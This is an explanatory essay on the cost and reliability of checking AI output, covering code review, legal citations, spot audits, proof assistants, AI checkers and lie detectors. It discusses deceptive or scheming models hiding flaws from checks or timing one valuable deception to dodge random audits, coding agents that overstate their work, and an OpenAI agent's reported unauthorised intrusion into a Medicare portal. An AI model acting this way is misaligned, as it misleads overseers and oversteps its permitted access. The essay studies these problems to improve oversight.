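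This is evidence against the worry that less human review quickly ruins the code. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught little, or the automated reviewers caught as much. But a company reverses a change only when somebody notices a problem, so a well-hidden fault would not appear in these figures. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The company also chose which pull requests to label as AI-written, and it may have used AI for safer changes.

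Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can read the code, is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a human wrote with an AI were closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the study weighted its figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

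### When the check tests something else

A user can run a check every time and still miss a serious flaw that the check doesn't test for. Suppose an AI writes a program that exports a shop's customer list, and the tests confirm that every customer appears once with the right address. The program could pass these tests and still leave a copy of the list in a folder that anyone can open. The tests would catch the extra copy only if someone had thought to look for one, and nobody can list everything a program should not do.

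Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Testing a random sample works well for faults that affect many inputs. If a million random inputs all give the right result, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the function fails on no more than about three inputs in a million. But a function that fails only when the first number has one particular value out of the 4.3 billion possible would pass a million random tests 99.98 per cent of the time. A mistake could happen to be this rare, but someone who wanted to hide a fault would make it rare on purpose.

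The free check on legal citations has the same limit. Looking up a citation shows that the case exists, but somebody has to read the case to see whether it supports the lawyer's point. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass a search in KeyCite, a commercial citation-checking service, and perhaps a quick skim. To find out whether a later court has overturned the case, a lawyer needs a citator, a tool that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions.

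Some mistakes don't involve citations. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Catching these mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. So the check the client needs may take hours of skilled work, even though checking for fake cases is free.

### Wentworth's household goods

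The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth believes that hidden flaws of this kind are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. But because buyers don't notice such flaws, they don't look for products without them, and manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

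His example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the window while warm air from outside leaks into the building to replace it. A buyer who stands in front of one feels cold air and concludes that it works. Her check is quick and accurate, but she learns little from it about how well the machine cools the room.

Wentworth also argues, more abstractly, that a producer can stick to methods she understands, while a verifier has to handle anything a producer might give her, including things designed to fool her. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

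Wentworth applies this to outsourced software. A contractor sends back a large block of code, and the customer wants to know that it does what she needs and has no security holes. She could use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. But he argues that writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code. That puts the cost ratio at 1 or above, even though running the program a few times takes almost no effort.

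If Wentworth is right, people who delegate AI safety research to AI systems will get work with important flaws that they don't know how to look for. He says Paul Christiano, by contrast, thinks verifying solutions is generally easy and so expects such delegation to go well.

A user doesn't need to be able to judge every possible output if she can reject the ones she can't follow, but this protects her only when she knows that she is confused. If she asks for a program that stops and gets one she can't understand, she can ask for a simpler one. She won't know to reject an output that looks simple when she has missed something, and a deceptive system would try to produce outputs like that.

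Defenders of delegation argue that a second AI could point out what a human checker missed. Finding a security hole may take an expert weeks, but confirming it is often easy once someone has shown where it is and how it works. This is a strong argument because AI can do the search, leaving a person only a small check. But confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others. The second AI also has to find the flaw and report it, and some of the reviewer models used by a Redwood Research author were misled by other agents' write-ups.

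Wentworth is also sceptical of the claim that people rarely come across flaws that are hard to confirm. If such flaws were common, people would mostly fail to notice them, so their apparent rarity is weak evidence. This reasoning is logically sound, but it makes his view hard to test. He accepts that testing it would take a lot of work, because it would mean researching many products in depth.

Another objection is that he sets the wrong standard. Almost any product could be better with enough effort, but it should be judged by whether it leaves the buyer better off than going without it. A refrigerator with a hidden flaw still keeps food cold, and hardly anyone could build a better one. One commenter on the post added that when he researched popular products, he mostly found good features he hadn't known about.

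This objection seems right about refrigerators. People benefit enormously from products they can't fully check, because the hidden flaws usually do much less harm than the products do good. Wentworth's argument is stronger where one hidden flaw could outweigh all the benefits, as it could in a safety assessment of a powerful AI. But his evidence comes from products whose makers had little reason to fix certain flaws, and he doesn't measure how common or harmful those flaws are. Even he thinks delegating most alignment work to AI has a significant chance of succeeding.

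### Checking selects for what it misses

Suppose that 5 per cent of a system's outputs are misleading, and that a fifth of those have flaws which the user's check can't detect at all. The check catches 95 per cent of the others and never rejects a good output. For 10,000 outputs, the numbers are:

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 10,000 | 9,620 |
| Misleading in a way the check can detect | 400 | 20 |
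| Misleading in a way the check can't detect | 100 | 100 |
| Share of outputs that are misleading | 5% | 1.2% |

The check has removed about three quarters of the misleading outputs, but five in six of those that remain are invisible to it, up from one in five at the start.

The user is likely to overestimate her protection. If she has tested the check on known errors, she will believe that it catches 95 per cent of misleading outputs. After it rejects 380 outputs, she will calculate that about 400 were misleading and that 20 got through, when in fact 120 did.

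Running the same check more carefully barely helps. Even if it caught every flaw it could detect, 100 misleading outputs would remain, or about 1.04 per cent of those the reviewer accepts. A different check that caught only half of those 100 would lower the rate further, to about 0.7 per cent. A second reviewer is therefore most useful if she looks for different things from the first.

The problem can get worse if developers train the system against the check. Suppose training removes nine in ten of the detectable flaws and none of the others. The user now rejects 38 outputs instead of 380, so the system appears ten times as reliable. But the number of misleading outputs she accepts falls only from 120 to 102.

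Now suppose that training makes half of the removed flaws undetectable instead of eliminating them. She still rejects 38 outputs, but she accepts 282 misleading ones, more than twice as many as before training. From her rejections alone, she can't tell whether training eliminated all of those flaws or hid half of them. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, training on human approval similarly left about as many wrong programs as before but made people more likely to accept them.

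Court filings may be going through a similar change. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. A lookup tool finds invented cases but misses false statements about real ones. So Charlotin's count could have fallen because AI is making fewer mistakes, as he believes, or partly because its mistakes have become harder for courts to notice. Researchers could find out by reading every case cited in a random sample of briefs, which would take far more work than looking up the citations.

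### When the harm comes first

A good check can also come too late. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and a reviewer skims its log each evening and spots every harmful action. That is enough protection if the agent edits drafts, because she can undo its mistakes, but not if it sends emails to customers or deletes the only copy of a file. To prevent such harm, she would have to approve each action in advance, which would take almost 17 hours a day at 30 seconds an action.

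Sullivan & Cromwell's motion carried a similar risk. The firm asked for ex parte relief, an order that a judge can make without first hearing from the other side. The opposing lawyers caught the errors, but their check can't prevent an order that a judge grants before they have read the motion.

A case involving OpenAI shows how long the delay can be. In June 2026, one of its internal agents was assigned to research medical spending, running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. The reported problem is what the agent did, not that it misled anyone, so this was not deception.

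Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents that an Australian minister released in November. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Agency staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

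Anyone who received the agent's spending figures could have compared them with published statistics in a few minutes, but that would not have revealed the agent's intrusion. A reviewer reading the log of this run might have noticed the intrusion quickly, but she would first have had to find the log. Even at one second each, a billion logs would take a person more than 30 years to read. And even if she had found the right log, the agent would already have opened the files by then.

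An intrusion that did serious, lasting damage would fail Christiano's low-stakes condition, but the harm in this case may have been small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a broader compromise of the network. But the statement about patient records rests on OpenAI's own review. The Australian investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect the breach.

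## What keeps some hard-to-check settings safe?

Some work is hard to check, or shows its results late, but does little harm when it goes wrong. This may be because little is at stake or because the decision also rests on other evidence. A few thorough checks may be enough to expose a system that regularly misleads people. Sometimes the same question can also be answered in a form that anyone can check.

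### Small losses and other sources

Suppose a couple ask a chatbot which of ten films showing nearby they would enjoy most. To check its answer, they would have to watch all ten, which is also what they would have to do without the chatbot, so the cost ratio is about 1. If they see only one film, they will never learn whether another would have been better. The worst outcome is a dull evening, so deception does little harm here even though it should be dangerous by both measures. If a bad choice costs them $10, a chatbot that always promoted its sponsor's film would cost them at most $10 each time, and they would be right not to check.

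Small losses can add up across users. If a chatbot steers ten million people towards a product that is $2 worse than the one they would have chosen, they lose $20 million in total. None of them has a reason to investigate a $2 loss, but a regulator who can compare thousands of recommendations has a reason to investigate the total.

Users can also limit their losses. A chain with 50 shops can try an AI's sales strategy in one of them. If the strategy turns out badly after two years, the other 49 shops have lost nothing from it.

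Other sources of evidence help in a similar way. Suppose a company asks an AI whether to open a new branch but also consults its sales staff and a local agent. If the AI's memo changes the decision only one time in ten, a misleading memo that would cost the company $20,000 when it changes the decision costs $2,000 on average. Disagreement between sources is also an easily noticed warning. If two forecasts put first-year sales near $1 million and a third puts them at $3 million, the company knows to look more closely, even though redoing any of the forecasts would be expensive.

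Comparing sources works only if they are independent. If three advisers each give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases. If all three get their answer from the same model, and it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they will all be wrong in 10 per cent of cases. A company may not notice that its sources are no longer independent, because its sales staff and local agent can start using the same chatbot without telling anyone.

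### Spot checks

A user who can't afford to check everything can check a random sample. Suppose 2 per cent of a system's outputs are misleading, and she audits 5 per cent of them with a check that never misses. Each output then has a 2% × 5%, or one in 1,000, chance of being both misleading and audited. The chance of catching at least one misleading output among n is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| | 1,000 outputs | 3,000 outputs |
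|---|---|---|
| Expected number of audits | 50 | 150 |
| Expected number of misleading outputs | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of catching at least one | 63% | 95% |
| Chance of catching the deception if there is only one | 5% | 5% |

At $900 a check, 150 audits cost $135,000, while checking all 3,000 outputs would cost $2.7 million. Users who each see few outputs may also be able to afford the audits if they share their findings. Someone who uses a model 60 times a year would take 50 years to see 3,000 outputs, but 50 such users would together see that many in one year.

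If a user audits 5 per cent of a system's outputs, an average of 19 misleading ones get through before she catches one. This number doesn't depend on how often the system misleads. A system that misleads ten times as often gets caught ten times sooner, after doing the same damage. If each misleading output costs $20,000, the average damage is $380,000, and auditing 20 per cent of outputs would cut it to $80,000. Spot checks are therefore enough for a user who can absorb a number of losses and will act on what she finds.

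Real audits also miss some misleading outputs. If an audit finds only half of the misleading outputs it examines, the chance of catching at least one falls from 63 to 39 per cent in 1,000 outputs and from 95 to 78 per cent in 3,000. Repeating the audit doesn't help with flaws it can never detect.

Spot checks work against a system that misleads regularly because the user has many chances to catch it. They fail against a system that is honest 2,999 times and misleads once, when it recommends a $10 million payment. A user who audits 5 per cent of outputs at random has a 5 per cent chance of auditing that recommendation, however many honest outputs came before it. To have a 95 per cent chance, she would have to audit 95 per cent of all outputs.

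She can do better by choosing what to audit. If only 30 of the 3,000 outputs could cause a loss that large, checking all 30 costs $27,000. But she has to know in advance which ones they are. That is easy with payments, which have a stated amount, and much harder with software, where a small change to an obscure file can open a security hole.

Most of the evidence on current models suggests that their deception is something like a habit. The coding agents that overstated their work did so across many tasks and without carefully choosing when, so random audits should expose them. Random audits would be less likely to catch a scheming model that waited for one valuable opportunity, especially if it could tell which outputs people were likely to audit.

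### Two answers from AI mathematicians

The form of an answer can affect how much work it takes to check. Two mathematical results from 2026 show how large the difference can be.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, even distant ones, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

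Alpöge's map, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it out, turns x, y and z into:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, a reader has to confirm that the determinant is the same everywhere and that two different points map to the same point. Some routine algebra shows that the determinant is always −2. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both brackets equal −1/2, so the first line is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 and the other two lines are 0. The point (0, 0, −1/4) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0).

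Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* reports that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was 216 characters long and that people could check it by hand within a day. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog, describes the check as "an extremely quick verification". In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with a proof assistant in an entry dated 20 July, the day they give for the announcement.

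Understanding the map took longer. Tao's post, dated 21 July, explains much of it geometrically but leaves one key step as a "miracle" that only a calculation confirms. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates a geometric explanation by another mathematician, Speyer, to 23 July. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, received the map within hours but couldn't see how anyone had found it. In September he published a route to a counterexample that uses only elementary mathematics, in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026). But people could know that the map worked without an explanation and without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the model.

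The second result came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* shows that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, the points can form at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

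Nobody can check this by drawing the points and counting pairs. In a simplified version of the proof, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. By that bound alone, the number of points would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the pairs outnumbered them two to one. A later refinement raised δ to 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026). Readers have to follow the proof itself, which uses infinite towers of number systems from a branch of mathematics that most geometers don't know.

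The OpenAI paper prints the model's final answer word for word, in about three pages. Hindustan Times says the model's output ran to about 125 pages, which may describe the working that came before the answer. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* puts that working at "hundreds of pages". OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*.

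Three dense pages were still hard to check for anyone without the right training. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, gives a shorter, "digested" proof and their own reflections. One of them, Daniel Litt, already knew the number theory involved and quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct. Another, Timothy Gowers, who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail.

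The digested version made the proof easier to check for everyone who came later. Will Sawin noticed that the proof could use one prime number where the model had used many, and Victor Wang thinks a reader with a term or two of graduate number theory can follow the result. Wang also suspects that people would have been less willing to spend time on the details if the digested argument had been a bit longer.

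A claim that something exists can be easy to check, because one example settles it. The Jacobian conjecture denied that a certain kind of map exists, so Claude could refute it by producing one such map, which took three lines to check. A claimed proof of the conjecture could not have been checked so quickly. Similarly, a user can confirm in a minute that a cheaper supplier exists if the AI links to its price list, but confirming that no cheaper supplier exists takes a full search. This is discouraging for safety assessments, because "this system has no hidden goal" is also a claim that something does not exist.

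### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. *Beyond the Library* (2026) used AI agents to translate the unit-distance disproof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation assumes two earlier theorems, which the researchers compared by hand with the original sources.

A reader who trusts Lean can skip almost all of those lines and read only the statement of the final theorem, the definitions it uses and the two assumed theorems. A second formal version, by a system called Aleph Prover, is roughly 33,000 lines long. The two versions support each other on the main argument, but they assume the same two theorems, so an error in those would affect both.

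Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The statement of the unit-distance result depends on what "distance" means. *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* specifies ordinary straight-line distance and warns against using the sup metric, which takes the larger of two points' horizontal and vertical separations. The sup metric would make the problem trivial. If 50 points are close together on a short vertical line and another 50 are on a matching line one unit to the right, every point on the left is exactly one unit from every point on the right, which gives 2,500 pairs from 100 points. Lean would accept a proof of the sup-metric version based on this arrangement, but the proof wouldn't answer Erdős's question.

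A correct proof also doesn't show that the result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Smithsonian magazine reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, said that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. A proof assistant could have confirmed all ten proofs without revealing that the problems had already been solved.

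Machine-checked proof therefore helps most when people can briefly state what they want. A theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove. Wentworth argues that for much ordinary software, writing the statement would take as much work as writing the program. Nobody knows how to write such a statement for a retirement plan.

### AI systems as checkers

Another way to make checking cheaper is to have a second AI do it. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested several checking methods in *Sherlock*, such as having a model revise its own answer, taking the most common of several answers, and having two models debate. Checking one output once increased the running time by up to 28.9 times and the cost by up to 53.2 times.

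These multiples are large because the AI's own work costs so little. If a draft costs 10 cents in model use, even the most expensive of these checks, with its 53-fold increase, brings the total to about $5, far less than the $900 that a human check costs in the earlier example.

How much the checks catch matters more. Ro and colleagues found that costlier checks weren't always more accurate, and that redundant checking sometimes made answers worse. Their system, Sherlock, checks only the steps where an error is most likely to spoil the result, usually the last step and then the first. It raised accuracy by an average of 18.3 per cent compared with no checking. They chose those steps by inserting faults modelled on agents' ordinary failures, such as a lost instruction or faulty reasoning. A deceptive agent that knew which steps Sherlock checks could put its flaw in a different one.

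AI checkers also do worse when checking is harder for them. In the puzzle experiments by Yang and colleagues, models adopted a wrong answer far more often when they had to combine many clues to refute it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that even a successful check may have no effect on what a model does. They gave 12 models proposed answers from outside sources, and in separate trials asked the same models whether those answers were valid. On some logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer still used it 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Correct rejections had the most effect on the models' behaviour where checking took the least effort.

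This failure may have a simple remedy. A developer could ask one model only for a verdict and have an ordinary program discard any answer the model rejects. The verdict would then take effect even if the model would not have acted on it.

That remedy doesn't help when the checker makes the same mistake as the model it checks. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a faulty calculator that reports 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. A model that checks only the last digit will accept this answer, especially if it would have made the same mistake itself. Across all 12 models, an answer was more persuasive if the model already found it plausible, and a model's own typical errors fooled it more than errors from elsewhere.

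Suppose 5 per cent of a model's outputs are wrong and a second model, used as a checker, catches 80 per cent of errors. If the checker's failures are unrelated to the first model's, 1 per cent of outputs are wrong and get through. If the two models share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, the checker misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so 3 per cent get through. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring this below 2.5 per cent. A checker from another developer should help if it learned from different data and makes different mistakes.

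An imperfect checker can still save people a lot of work by rejecting many attempts before anyone reads them. OpenAI sent the unit-distance answer through an AI grading system first, and its researchers examined the proof closely only after the system reported high confidence. But we don't know how many wrong proofs the graders approved. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

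### Lie detectors

A reliable lie detector would avoid much of the difficulty of checking claims. If a program could detect from a model's internal activity that the model didn't believe its statement, checking a claim about retirement planning would be no harder than checking a sum. The detector would miss honest errors and some sycophancy, but it would catch deliberate lies on any subject.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested current lie detectors in *Did you lie?*. Testing a lie detector requires models that say one thing and believe another, but they found little evidence that the trained models in earlier studies did this. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just be repeating a phrase.

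They therefore trained 13 test models that revealed their beliefs in their written reasoning. One believed that the user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb and gave the user's sex as its reason. When asked the user's sex directly, it denied knowing.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Two of the detectors read the model's internal activity, one used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, and one was another AI that read the model's reasoning.

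On 31 models that were only instructed to lie, all four detectors tended to do better with more capable models. The three detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 trained models, down from between 0.81 and 0.85 on the underlying models when instructed to lie. The fourth, an AI that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had selected test models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs, so this detector might do worse on a model whose reasoning didn't.

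They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a claim with 95 per cent confidence that it has no hidden goal. But they consider it plausible to use a detector as one of several tools for finding suspicious behaviour.

An imperfect lie detector could help spot checks find more lies. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are lies, and a detector catches 82 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 18 per cent of honest outputs. It flags 1,928 outputs, of which 164 are lies. A flag is weak evidence against any one output, since more than nine in ten flagged outputs are honest. But an auditor who checked 1,928 outputs at random would find only about 39 lies, less than a quarter as many as she would find by checking the flagged ones. A detector that scored 0.5 would be no better than choosing outputs at random.

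Even this modest use depends on the detector working as well on real deception as it did in the tests. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detectors, and a model that learned to evade them could steer auditors towards its honest outputs.

### Is AI making checking cheaper?

The best evidence that formal checking is getting faster comes from mathematics. Thomas Hales and his colleagues needed more than a decade to produce a machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about stacking spheres, and finished in 2014. OpenAI announced the unit-distance disproof on 20 May 2026, and *Beyond the Library* reported a formal version of it in June. Hales's proof was far longer and relied on huge computer calculations, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. But AI agents clearly now do much of the work of translating proofs into a form that a program can check.

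The evidence on the other side is mostly about how much there is to check. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed changes per reviewer roughly doubled, so reviewers could have kept up without working extra hours only if each review took about half as long. The total amount of checking can grow even when each output takes less time to check.

People may also become worse at checking AI's work. Hindustan Times cites a study of Polish doctors who found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they began using AI regularly, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the fall is what Catalini and colleagues' model would predict for experts who get less practice. The same article mentions an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers worked 19 per cent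 more slowly with AI while believing they were 20 per cent faster. They used tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools.

Tao expects the bottleneck in mathematics to move. In a talk that Hindustan Times reports, he said that after someone generates a proof, people verify it, explain it, publish it and finally connect it with what mathematicians already know. He thinks AI will help least with the last step, which he also considers the most valuable. If he is right, mathematicians will have many results that they know are true but don't understand.

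Neither side's evidence measures how the cost of the same check has changed from year to year, and the improvements in mathematics depend on having a precise statement for a program to check. In medicine or policy analysis, AI can find sources and redo calculations quickly, which removes part of the cost but leaves the part that requires judgement. Even a partial saving can change whether a user should delegate. Suppose AI tools cut the earlier $900 check to $450 without making it less accurate, and 5 per cent of drafts are misleading. At the old price, the user should do the work herself for $1,000, but now delegating and checking costs her $605. If she then orders more than twice as many drafts as she could afford to check before, she will again have to leave some unchecked.
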